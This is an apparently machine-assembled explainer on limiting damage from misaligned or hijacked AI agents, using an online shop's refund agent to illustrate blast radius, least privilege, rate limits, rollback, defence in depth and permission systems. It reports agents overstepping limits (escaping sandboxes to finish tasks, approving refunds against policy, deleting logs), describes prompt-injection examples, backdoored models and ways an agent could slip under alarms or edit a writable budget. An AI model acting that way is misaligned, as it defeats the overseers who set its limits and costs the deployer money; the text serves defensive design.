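# Designing AI deployments to limit damage once alignment has already failed

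## What it means to limit damage after an AI agent has gone wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using tools such as files, code, accounts and websites. The people who build and deploy agents can make them safer in two ways. The first is prevention, which makes harmful behaviour rarer, for instance through better training, clearer instructions or filters on what the agent reads. The second is damage limitation, which means assuming that some harmful behaviour will happen anyway and setting up the deployment so that it does little damage. Damage limitation is useful even when prevention is good, just as seat belts are useful in a car with good brakes.

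Governments now recommend planning for failure in this way. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance tells organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

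### How an agent gets power over real systems

A language model on its own produces text. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes how that text becomes action. The model writes a structured request that names an operation, such as sending an email, and fills in the details. Ordinary software around the model passes the request to a system that can carry it out, which may be a program on the same machine or a remote cloud service. The result comes back to the model as more text, and the model keeps writing requests until the task is finished. Each request depends on what the model has read so far, some of which comes from strangers, so the sequence is not fixed in advance.

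The systems an agent connects to check a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder use them. An agent that holds a credential can do anything the credential permits, whether or not the task calls for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an agent that installs security patches. Its owner has given it broad write access across the file system for this job. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

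An online shop might hand its customer service to an agent with three tools, which let it read orders, issue refunds and write to the shop's database to change delivery addresses or mark goods as returned. Amazon's cloud division added features of this kind to its customer-service product on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). *τ-bench* (2024), an earlier research benchmark, includes a retail agent that cancels orders, exchanges goods and edits addresses under a written policy.

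### What counts as an alignment failure

An alignment failure occurs when an agent does something harmful that neither its developer nor its user wanted. In the example, the shop counts as both the user, since the agent works for it, and the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. An agent could realistically go wrong when handling refunds. The South Korean news site Digital Today quotes an IBM vice president, Suja Viswesan, on a customer-service agent that ignored its refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

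An agent can issue a wrong refund by simple mistake. In a task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a customer wants refunds on several items from one order, and the payment system returns "processing" for the first refund. An agent that mistook this for a failure and tried again could pay the customer twice for the same item.

The agent can also go wrong because its goal differs from what the shop intended. The cyber agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require restarts. A shop agent whose training rewarded high customer ratings might learn that giving refunds raises its ratings.

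An outsider can also hijack an agent through prompt injection. The attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. For example, someone could write "refund the last hundred orders to this account" in a complaint form.

Many writers would call only the misaligned goal an alignment failure. Muruaga, for example, treats a hijacked agent that misuses its permissions as a failure of authorisation. Using the term for all three cases suits damage limitation better, because the shop has lost the money in each and most of the ways to limit the loss are the same.

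### Probability, and the three parts of severity

Expected harm is the probability of a failure times its severity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the risk of its own deployments along the same line in *How we contain Claude across products*. Prevention works on the probability. Damage limitation works on the severity, which depends on how much the agent can reach, how long it acts before something stops it, and how much of the harm somebody can undo. A rough formula shows how these fit together:

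severity = min(R, v × T) × (1 − u)

R is the value of everything the agent's access lets it damage, so the damage can never exceed R. The agent does damage at a speed v for a time T, until something outside it intervenes. The shop can then undo a share u of the damage. The first factor, min(R, v × T), measures the agent's blast radius, which is everything it could damage before something outside it stops it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, with a new authorisation decision as the stopping point.

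Suppose the shop has 40,000 orders that can still be refunded, at $50 each, so R is $2 million. The agent starts refunding orders that do not qualify, at 30 a minute, and staff notice after eight hours. By then the agent has issued $720,000 in refunds. If the shop recovers 40% of that money, it loses $432,000. The table shows how different limits change the result. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic would work the same way in a real shop.

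| Limit in place | Refunds issued before the stop | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $720,000 | $432,000 |
| Half the orders out of the agent's reach | $720,000 | $432,000 |
| Refund budget of $10,000 a night | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| At most 2 refunds a minute | $48,000 | $28,800 |
| Automatic stop after 30 minutes | $45,000 | $27,000 |
| 2 refunds a minute and the automatic stop | $3,000 | $1,800 |
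| Every refund waits 24 hours before payment | $720,000 | $0 |

Halving the agent's reach doesn't reduce the loss here, because the agent would not have got through the other half by morning anyway. A limit on reach only helps if it is lower than what the agent can get done in the time available. The effects of limiting speed and time multiply, so fairly mild limits on both bring the loss under $2,000.

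No alarm, however, is quick enough to stop a single fast action. If the agent can delete the order database with one command, the damage depends only on what the agent can reach and whether the deletion can be undone.

### What each measure changes in the shop

Containment means setting technical boundaries on what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. A common form is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted access to files, networks and other systems. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents, and recommends that the permitted scope should change as the task changes.

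Both ideas need enforcement outside the model. The retail policy in *τ-bench* requires the agent to help only one user per conversation and to refuse requests that concern anybody else. As an instruction to the agent, that rule is prevention because it makes a breach less likely. The shop can turn it into containment by having its software issue a token when a customer logs in. The token opens only that customer's orders and expires when the chat ends. Jarmak argues that, in general, a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce an agent's access, because the same process still holds the same credentials.

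The shop can restrict the other two tools in the same way. The refund tool can send money only to the card used for the order, and never more than the original price. The database tool offers a few fixed operations, such as "mark as returned", instead of unrestricted access to every table. Jarmak recommends read-only access by default, with a short-lived permission for each kind of write. The shop should also check for ways around these limits. An agent that cannot delete records may still be able to fetch an administrator's password from a file, or ask another service to delete them.

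To shorten the time an agent can act, the shop needs a way to stop it. Rate limits also help, because they lower v without changing T, so each minute of delay does less damage. The Singapore Consensus describes escalating responses, from slowing the agent down to pausing it, isolating it and finally shutting it off, and says that the controls should sit outside the agent's own reasoning loop. For the shop, this could mean an hourly cap on refunds and an alarm that withdraws the refund token when the total looks odd. The agent could still answer questions about deliveries. *Airlock* (2026) describes a similar partial stop in a home-automation scenario, where withdrawing only the permission to control lamps blocked every tainted lamp command and left the assistant able to reply. It also states that any such stop prevents harm only if it arrives before the harmful action takes effect.

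Rollback, finally, means restoring a system to its state before the agent acted. It works well for the shop's database if the shop keeps earlier versions, but badly for money. Once the bank has paid a refund, the shop can only ask for the money back or charge the customer again. This is called a compensating action, a new action that offsets one nobody can reverse. The 24-hour wait in the table helps because refunds are still easy to cancel during it, though it annoys customers who are owed one. For some harms u is zero. For example, if the agent sends a customer's home address to a stranger, restoring a backup doesn't undo the disclosure.

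Backups also have to survive the failure they are meant to protect against. Jarmak argues that no credential within the agent's reach should have permission to delete or rewrite them, or to shorten the time the shop keeps them. Otherwise the database and its backups share a failure domain, meaning that one fault or stolen credential can take down both.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest sorting an agent's actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a wrong one would do. The shop might let the agent change delivery addresses freely, send refunds above $200 to an employee, and forbid deletions. Huang and Zhou also acknowledge that tighter containment makes an agent less capable. For example, a shop agent that sees only one customer's orders at a time will not notice that five customers share a card.

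### One boundary against mistakes, bad goals and hijackers

The main attraction of damage limitation is that the deployer does not have to guess in advance how the agent will fail. Preventive measures tend to address one cause. A clearer refund policy helps an agent that misreads the policy but not one that follows planted instructions, and a filter for planted instructions does not stop an agent that has learned to give refunds to get good ratings. The nightly refund budget limits the loss in all three cases, because the payment software declines any refund that would bring the total above $10,000, whatever the agent's reason for requesting it. Anthropic makes the same argument about credentials. If they never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

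The causes do differ in one important respect, which is whether the agent is looking for a way around its limits. Suppose the shop's limits contain a gap that one in 10,000 of a confused agent's odd actions would get through. The shop could run for years without trouble. But if the limits obstruct an agent's goal and it can reason about them, it may search for the gap, and the low odds of hitting it by accident then offer little protection. An agent can do this without malice. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox simply to complete their task.

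Each limit in the shop looks weaker against an agent that searches for ways around it. If the refund budget is stored in a database the agent can write to, the agent can raise it. If the alarm goes off at 20 refunds an hour, the agent can issue 19 an hour for months, making T, which the alarm was supposed to keep short, very long. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days, an agent that corrupts records slowly enough leaves no clean copy to restore. An accident could also produce any of these outcomes, but only through bad luck.

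A hijacker can also search for the boundaries on an agent's actions by watching which actions succeed. Muruaga's threat model includes such an attacker but assumes that the attacker cannot break into the software that enforces the boundaries. That assumption may not hold against a sufficiently capable agent, and much current guidance does not claim to cover that case. The controls in the Singapore Consensus are meant for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, not for agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as engineered.

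A record of few accidents is weak evidence that the same limits would hold against an agent trying to get past them, so the deployer has to test for that separately. Jarmak proposes attempting the forbidden action with the agent's own credentials, checking that the enforcing system blocks it, and repeating the test whenever a role or tool changes. This test covers only the routes somebody thought to try, and a capable agent may think of others. If the shop can do without one of the agent's abilities, such as paying refunds to a new account, removing it is safer than writing a rule about its use.

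## Theory: why reducing severity is a separate duty from preventing failure

Reducing the severity of a failure is a separate duty from preventing it, because a company can fulfil one duty and still breach the other. A shop could train its refund agent carefully and still be at fault for letting it pay out unlimited sums overnight. Economists, engineers and judges have all worked out versions of this idea, which is much older than AI agents.

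### Spending on the chance of a loss or on its size

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker separated the two kinds of precaution in 1972. They used "self-protection" for effort that lowers the probability of a loss, such as installing a burglar alarm, and "self-insurance" for effort that lowers its size, such as keeping valuables in a safe. The second name is a little confusing because no insurer is involved, but Ehrlich kept it in later work, including *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012). In an AI deployment, preventing failure is self-protection and limiting the damage is self-insurance.

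Suppose an alarm and a safe each cost $500 and save the same amount on average. If the alarm fails to deter burglars, the homeowner loses her jewellery and is $500 worse off than if she had never bought the alarm. With the safe, she would lose less in the same burglary, even after counting its price. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* models people who can also put money aside, and finds that the more risk-averse always choose more self-insurance, such as the safe, but choose more self-protection, such as the alarm, only if the loss is unlikely enough. A deployer or regulator that worries mainly about the worst case therefore has a reason to favour damage limitation that would not show up in a comparison of average losses.

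### Cars that will crash and reactors that might melt

For a long time, road safety meant preventing crashes. Hugh De Haven, a pilot in the First World War, had survived a serious crash and wondered why milder ones had killed other people. In 1942 he published a study of people who had lived through falls of up to 150 feet. Later researchers confirmed that the human body can survive most crashes if the vehicle holds and cushions it properly.

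In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, Haddon (1967) turned this into a general scheme. The pre-crash phase covers whatever makes a crash likely, such as drunken driving or a blown tyre. The crash phase covers what determines the injuries during the crash, such as doors that fly open. The post-crash phase covers what happens to the survivors, which depends on ambulances and hospitals. In the severity formula from the previous section, the crash phase corresponds to how much the agent can reach, how fast it acts and for how long. The post-crash phase corresponds to the share of the damage that is reversible.

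Haddon was also answering people who argued that nobody needed to design for crashes because cars and drivers should not crash in the first place. He estimated that at least one in five US cars would eventually be in a crash that injured somebody by throwing them against the interior. A manufacturer selling millions of cars could be sure that many would crash, whoever was to blame. Preliminary research also suggested that steering columns built to absorb the impact reduced drivers' deaths and injuries by 70 to 80%. Both facts matter to Haddon's argument, because a manufacturer would hardly owe its customers a steering column that did little good or that almost none of them would ever need. US courts came to accept similar reasoning in the doctrine of crashworthiness, which makes a manufacturer liable for injuries its design made worse in an accident it did not cause.

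Nuclear engineers formally separated mitigation from prevention. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by a group of its advisers, sets out five levels of defence, each of which takes over if the one before it fails. The last column of the table gives only loose equivalents for the online shop.

| Level | Aim in a nuclear plant | Rough counterpart in the shop |
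|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | A well-trained agent and a clear refund policy |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | An alarm when refunds look odd |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | A nightly refund budget |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Withdrawing all the agent's credentials and restoring backups |
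| 5 | Limit the harm from radioactive releases | Warning and compensating customers |

The IAEA advisers put prevention first, reasoning that a plant generally performs worse outside its normal operating conditions, which makes mitigation less effective and less predictable than prevention. But they did not think good prevention justified skipping the later levels. They considered it "inconsistent with defence in depth to dismiss off-site emergency plans", even if everybody expected the earlier levels to work. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels.

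The case for putting prevention first may be even stronger for AI agents than for nuclear reactors. A damaged reactor is hard to predict, but a misaligned agent might also try to escape containment.

### The Learned Hand test in two forms

None of this settles how much a deployer should spend. US negligence law has a rough test for that, which comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Somebody owes a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

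B < P × L

The ruling depended partly on damage limitation. In January 1944 two men working from a tug in New York harbour did a poor job of adjusting the mooring lines of a barge, the Anna C. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had been away for 21 hours. Hand did not think the bargee could have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the two men would have ignored any protest. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for help, and two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. Hand therefore let the barge's owner recover all of the "collision damages" from the two companies responsible for the tug's work, but made the owner bear a third of the "sinking damages".

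Taken literally, Hand's formula compares the burden with the whole expected loss, which is right only for a precaution that removes all of it. Most precautions remove part. The test then takes a different form depending on whether the precaution changes P or L:

- Prevention: B < (reduction in P) × L
- Damage limitation: B < P × (reduction in L)

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, an expected loss of $200,000 a year. Better training that halves the chance saves 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Containment that cuts the loss by 80% saves 2% of $8 million, or $160,000.

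A deployer that uses both training and containment cannot add these savings together, because the $260,000 total is more than the whole expected loss. Once containment has cut the loss to $2 million, halving the chance of failure through training saves only 1% of $2 million, or $20,000. If the training comes first, containment saves $80,000 instead of $160,000. The two together save $180,000 in either order.

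This overlap affects what the deployer owes. Suppose the training costs $30,000 a year and the containment costs $70,000.

| Precautions | Yearly cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Training only | $30,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Containment only | $70,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| Both | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |

Each precaution passes the Hand test by itself. If a deployer starts with training, containment still passes because it saves $80,000 and costs $70,000, so the deployer adopts both. If the deployer starts with containment, training fails because it saves only $20,000 and costs $30,000, so the deployer adopts containment alone, which has the lowest total cost. The result of testing one precaution at a time can therefore depend on the order, and a court would do better to compare whole packages of precautions.

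The duties are still separate in the sense defined at the start. A good record on prevention doesn't excuse a lack of containment unless it has made failure very unlikely. In this example, training would have to bring the yearly chance of failure below 0.875% before containment stopped being worth $70,000. But how much of one precaution a deployer owes depends on what it has already done about the other.

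### What follows if alignment is never certain

Many people who want to limit the damage from AI start from the claim that nobody can be sure an AI system is aligned. Gloor (2016) made an early argument of this kind in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, which was about superintelligent AI that might create suffering on an enormous scale. Gloor pointed out that if humans lose control of such a system, some outcomes would still be far worse than others. Some safety work should therefore try to make failures less bad, instead of less likely. Gloor called measures "fail-safe" if they would reduce the suffering an AI causes after humans lose control of it. One proposal was to give the AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal does not meet certain safety criteria. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* develops the same idea under the name "worst-case AI safety".

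Gloor also argued that steering away from a set of very bad outcomes may be easier than getting everything right. This applies well to ordinary deployments, since the shop can name a refund total it could not tolerate far more easily than it can define good customer service. The backup goal applies less well because it is part of the same AI whose goals have gone wrong.

The claim that alignment is uncertain has good support. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can reliably guarantee it for systems working in open-ended conditions. The argument is partly mathematical. For sufficiently general systems, checking an alignment property across all possible inputs is undecidable, meaning no procedure can always give the right answer. Großmann accepts that such results concern the worst case and do not rule out verifying a particular, restricted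 system. Experiments are more persuasive about the models that companies actually use. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite a 2024 study in which standard alignment training failed to remove a backdoor, a trigger in the prompt that switches a model to harmful behaviour. Such a model can appear safe in every test that doesn't include the trigger.

However, a duty to limit severity does not follow from uncertainty alone. Nobody can be certain about brakes either. Uncertainty shows only that P is above zero, and the Hand test needs P to be large enough to justify the cost. Rearranging the test gives the threshold:

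P > B ÷ (reduction in L)

In the shop, the nightly refund budget reduced the loss from one bad night from $432,000 to $6,000. If the budget costs $2,000 a year to run, the shop has a duty to have it whenever the yearly chance of such a night is above about 0.5%. The shop should therefore have the budget if it cannot show that the chance is lower than that, even without a theorem about the limits of verification. No theorem would justify a limit that cost more than the harm it avoided.

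Großmann points out that the number of tasks also matters, because rare failures add up. An agent that does serious harm once in a million tasks and handles ten million a year will do serious harm about ten times a year.

The mathematical argument is also a problem for any monitor that has to recognise harm before it can stop the agent. Großmann cites a proof that it is also undecidable, while a sufficiently general system is running, whether its next action will cause harm. The refund budget avoids this problem because it only adds up payments and compares the total with $10,000. The argument from uncertainty therefore best supports simple limits that software can check without understanding what the agent is doing. Such limits are crude, however, and the refund budget will refuse honest refunds on a busy night.

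Severity also needs separate attention because prevention can change which failures remain. Gloor worried about "near misses", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values and the result is worse than if they had failed completely. For example, the AI might fill the universe with creatures whose living conditions were meant to be good for them but make them miserable. A less extreme version could happen with today's agents, since the more capable models Anthropic describes make fewer mistakes but find more ways around obstacles. If training halved the 2% chance of failure but tripled the loss to $30 million, the expected loss would rise from $200,000 to $300,000, and a deployer that counted only how often its agents failed would mistake this for progress.

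### Layers that fail together

The calculations so far assume that containment works when the agent fails. Let q be the probability that containment holds, given that the agent has already gone wrong. The saving from containment is then:

P × q × (reduction in L)

In the earlier example, the saving is $160,000 if q is 1 and $80,000 if q is one half. A sandbox's record on ordinary days is a poor guide to q, because an agent that has gone wrong may be looking for gaps in the sandbox.

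Dung and Mai show how much the value of stacking many protections depends on whether they fail independently. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion if their failures are independent. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing and a single layer that failed 1% of the time would be safer.

Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found that three techniques that are cheap to use share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers. A model that pretends to be aligned during training could undermine all three. The comparison is theoretical and they call it exploratory, but it suggests that a deployer gains less than it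 might expect from adding another training method. Dung and Mai did not include monitoring and similar controls, but they consider these promising additions because they work so differently from the seven techniques.

Nuclear engineers require layers of protection to be independent. A fire can start an accident and also destroy the equipment for dealing with it. The IAEA advisers therefore wanted backup systems to be physically separated, with different kinds of equipment doing the same job. ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, also recommends using different technologies. By this standard, an AI monitor built on the same model as the shop's agent is a poor second layer, because a planted instruction that works on the agent could also work on the monitor. The payment company's refund limit is a better second layer, as long as the agent cannot change it.

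People can also be a shared cause of failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat recovery from a catastrophe separately from preventive control, but warn that both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. On a much smaller scale, a shop might rely on one engineer both to watch the agent and to restore the backups, so it would lose both safeguards if that engineer were ill.

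Independent layers are also easier to test. Suppose a deployer wants the chance of a disaster to be one in a million per task. With a single layer, it would need millions of trials to show the layer was that reliable. With three independent layers, each can fail once in 100 attempts, and a few thousand trials would be enough to check that. The IAEA advisers made the same point about reactors: with several independent levels, each component can have a moderate failure rate that engineers can observe. But the deployer still has to show that the layers are independent, which it can't do by testing them one at a time.

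Sometimes a second layer is not feasible. The IAEA advisers give the example of a reactor's pressure vessel suddenly bursting. Engineers have to rely on better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins to prevent this. An agent that can send private data to strangers poses a similar problem, so the shop has to rely on prevention or remove that ability.

### Whether containment invites riskier deployment

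Containment may also change how deployers behave. Moral hazard is the tendency of people with protection against a loss to take less care to avoid it. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, explained that insurance narrows the gap between the good outcome and the bad one, so people gain less from preventing the bad one. Containment affects a deployer in the same way, and in the worked example it reduced the value of better training from $100,000 to $20,000. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, find that a single decision maker who uses both kinds of measure can create a "self inflicted moral hazard". They studied how countries protect themselves, but a company choosing between training and a sandbox is in much the same position.

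A deployer that feels safer may also use more agents or give each agent more access, as Anthropic has done with its own. One uncontained agent with a 2% annual chance of causing a $10 million loss has an expected loss of $200,000 a year. Containment reduces the possible loss to $2 million and the expected loss to $40,000. If the deployer then runs ten contained agents, the public faces an expected loss of $400,000 a year, twice the original amount, even though each agent is five times safer.

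This objection is serious and its arithmetic is correct. But ten agents may do ten times as much useful work, and a deployer that pays for all the damage itself can decide whether that work is worth $400,000. The objection is strongest when the losses fall on people who gain little from the nine extra agents, such as customers whose data leaks.

Spending less on prevention is not always a mistake either. If the deployer neglected training because it trusted its containment, one contained agent would do more expected harm than the uncontained agent only if its chance of failure rose from 2% to more than 10%. But prevention becomes more valuable as the fleet grows. Training that halves the chance of failure for all ten contained agents reduces expected harm by $200,000, twice the reduction for the single uncontained agent.

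The expected annual loss is $400,000 whether the ten agents fail independently or together, but the chance of a very large loss differs greatly. If their failures are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one fails in a given year, but five would have to fail for the losses to reach $10 million, and the chance of that is below one in a million. But ten copies of one model could easily misread the same policy or follow the same planted instruction. If they always fail together, the deployer faces a 2% chance of losing $20 million, twice as much as the uncontained agent could have lost.

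The most useful reply to the objection is to limit the damage from the deployment as a whole. The chance that at least one of the ten agents fails cannot be more than 20%, however their failures are related. Capping the combined damage from all ten at $1 million a year would therefore keep the expected loss at or below the original $200,000. The shop can enforce such a cap on refunds by giving all its agents one shared budget. A cap is much harder to enforce for leaked data or damaged systems, because no software keeps a running total of the harm.

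Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can make people more careful if the premium falls when they take precautions. If a deployer's premium rose with each extra agent and fell when it could show good prevention, it would have a reason to keep working on both preventing failure and reducing severity.

The IAEA advisers relied instead on a rule that operators may not use accident management to excuse poor design at earlier levels, or run a plant with one element of defence missing because it has several others. Applied to agents, the rule would mean that a good sandbox does not excuse a deployer from safety testing. This conflicts with the Hand test, under which good containment can make some prevention not worth its cost. But the Hand test requires knowing P, L and q, and for a new kind of agent the deployer can only guess at them. A deployer that has just paid for containment is likely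 to overestimate q. A fixed minimum of prevention wastes some money if the deployer's guess was right, but it protects other people if the guess was wrong.

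## Models and experiments on limiting what an agent can reach

A deployer that relies on containment needs to know how much damage the agent could do within its limits, and how likely those limits are to hold once its alignment has failed. Formal models can bound the damage exactly, given sensible numbers. Experiments are needed to test whether the limits hold, and so far they cover only some kinds of failure.

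### A budget for damage

Muruaga gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do, and gives each agent a ceiling on the total it may use up in a session. The agent's blast radius is then:

resources in its scope whose score ≤ ceiling − amount already spent

Scope means the resources the agent has permission to use. Software outside the model keeps the running total and updates it before each action goes ahead.

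Suppose the online shop treats each kind of operation as a resource. Reading a customer's record scores 0.05, issuing a refund 0.3 and deleting the order database 0.9. All three are in the agent's scope, its ceiling is 0.6, and it has already used 0.2.

| Operation | Score | Now, with 0.4 left | After one refund, with 0.1 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | 0.05 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Issue a refund | 0.3 | Allowed | Blocked |
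| Delete the database | 0.9 | Blocked | Blocked |

After the refund, the agent can read two more records and then has to stop until a new session starts. It could not have deleted the database even with its full budget, because deletion, at 0.9, is above the ceiling.

Infrastructure operators assign the scores when they deploy the agent, and the bound is only as good as those scores. Muruaga suggests a weighted average: 40% for the number of people and systems affected, 40% for how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% for the sensitivity of the data. In one example, a customer's personal record scores 0.72 and a production database 0.88, so an agent with a ceiling of 0.6 could not open any customer record. To let it do so, the operators would have to raise the ceiling or lower the score. If they chose the new number just to keep the agent working, the budget would no longer be a good measure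 of damage.

The budget also resets each session. An agent that wrongly refunds one order in each of 1,000 chats never exceeds it, so the shop still needs its nightly limit on refunds.

### Why delegation cannot enlarge the radius

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents. The shop's main agent might pass every refund to a sub-agent, for instance. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's blast radius never includes anything outside its parent's:

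1. The sub-agent's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and the permissions for its own role. Everything in it is therefore in the parent's scope too.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's.
3. The sub-agent starts with its parent's spending already on its account, so it has spent at least as much.
4. It follows from steps 2 and 3 that the sub-agent has no more budget left than its parent. The parent could therefore afford anything the sub-agent can afford, and by step 1 it also has permission for it.

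The same argument applies if the sub-agent delegates again, so the radius cannot grow along the chain. If an attacker takes over the third agent, the damage stays within that agent's scope and remaining budget.

The proof assumes secure infrastructure that narrows the scope at each step, carries forward the amount already used, and applies the same scores to every agent. The result allows the radius to stay the same size, but Muruaga's default setting cuts the ceiling by 30% at each handover. In the shop, the refund agent's ceiling would fall from 0.6 to 0.42. With 0.2 already used, it would have 0.22 left, too little to issue a refund.

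The theorem covers a single chain, but a parent may start several sub-agents at once. Suppose the shop's agent, with 0.4 left, starts two refund agents at once, and the software keeps a separate account for each. Each has enough left for a refund, which uses 0.3, and neither has a larger radius than its parent. But if both issue one, the total used reaches 0.8, above the ceiling of 0.6.

Dividing the budget instead of copying it solves this. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, a parent agent's own budget shrinks by whatever it gives a child, so two agents cannot spend the same money. An early version let a parent give a negative amount, so giving a child minus $100 would have added $100 to the parent's budget. The next version fixed this, but a proof about budgets does not rule out bugs in the software that tracks them.

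### Influence outside the chain

An agent can also affect agents it hasn't delegated anything to. Suppose the shop's service agent writes notes in customers' files, and a purchasing agent reads them when deciding what to reorder. A false note about a wave of complaints could lead the purchasing agent to cancel a large order. Muruaga's theorem does not cover this, because the two agents are not in the same chain.

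*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) counts the links through which one agent can influence another. In this model, a link exists if one agent can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided the link reaches far enough across the organisation. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach through a series of links.

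Parisel also uses the term "blast radius", but for the distance between two actions in the company's structure. The distance is 0.5 if their resources belong to entirely separate divisions, and it falls by three quarters for each level of the hierarchy they share. Sensitive data can raise it to as much as double. In Parisel's example, an agent writes audit evidence in one division and reads legal records in another. The distance between these actions is 0.875, above the limit of 0.5, so the agent holds too much authority even though it has no links to other agents.

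A company satisfies Parisel's conditions if no agent's effective autonomy exceeds the distance limit, the company has explicitly approved every influential link, and no two agents can combine in certain forbidden ways. For example, an agent that requests access should not be able to influence the agent that approves it.

Muruaga's software checks each action as the agent proposes it, while Parisel's analysis happens before deployment and does not block anything. The analysis treats any possible influence as full control, so it will flag some links that could never do harm. It also ignores how destructive an action is, so reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero from each other. The shop could use Parisel's method to find the link between its service and purchasing agents, then use budgets or permissions to limit what the purchasing agent can do with a false note.

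### How software enforces the limits

Credentials are an obvious place to start limiting what an agent can reach, and they are often poorly protected. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many frameworks guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables, settings that other programs on the same machine can read. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) built a small agent on GPT-5.1 and ran it without defences ten times in each of four risky situations. The agent went beyond its task in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the situation, and did so in all ten runs that tested environment variables. Ten runs of an older model cannot establish a general rate, but removing secrets from the agent's environment is worthwhile whatever the rate is.

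*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, with a separate key for each service, so that an agent can use a key but not copy it. Another option, described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), is to issue a credential only when the agent needs it. In the shop, the agent would propose a refund, and a server would check the order and the amount before issuing a token for that refund. The agent still needs a credential to make the request, but the shop can give it one that proves which program is making the request and cannot move any money.

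Rules on tools can be more precise. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and details of every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, one of which is to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The rules allow the Slack post but no outgoing email, so the software blocks the forwarding and the agent finishes its task.

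Writing new rules for every task is tedious, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent gets more information. A planted instruction could fool that model too, so Progent passes each revision to a solver, a program that uses logic to check whether the new rules allow anything the old ones did not. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and those that add permissions need approval. In one benchmark, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

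*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because planted text could lead it to relax its own rules. The solver deals with that problem, as long as whoever approves new permissions is careful. The paper also points out that Progent covers only tool calls. Its rules can't stop an agent from telling a customer something false in a chat.

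*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data instead of to tools. A permission might allow an agent to read one day of a calendar, whether through a programming interface or on a web page. When the agent makes a request, the software lists the data the request needs, removes the data the agent has permission for, and allows the request only if nothing remains. If an agent may read 1 and 2 March but asks for 1 to 3 March, the software refuses the request because 3 March remains.

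This would suit the shop's rule that the agent may see only one customer's orders, but AC4A relies on each application to identify correctly which data a request touches. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point out that an application could use an AI model for that step, so they do not class AC4A's enforcement as deterministic. They surveyed 21 permission systems and found none that fully combined low effort for users, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement.

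File and network boundaries are cruder but cover more. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a layer that lets an agent open only one directory and its subfolders. Every tool has to go through that layer, or else an agent could run a script that reads the rest of the disk. Network boundaries have a similar weakness. In Goel's example, a sandboxed agent can start an automated software build, which then runs on another machine with production credentials.

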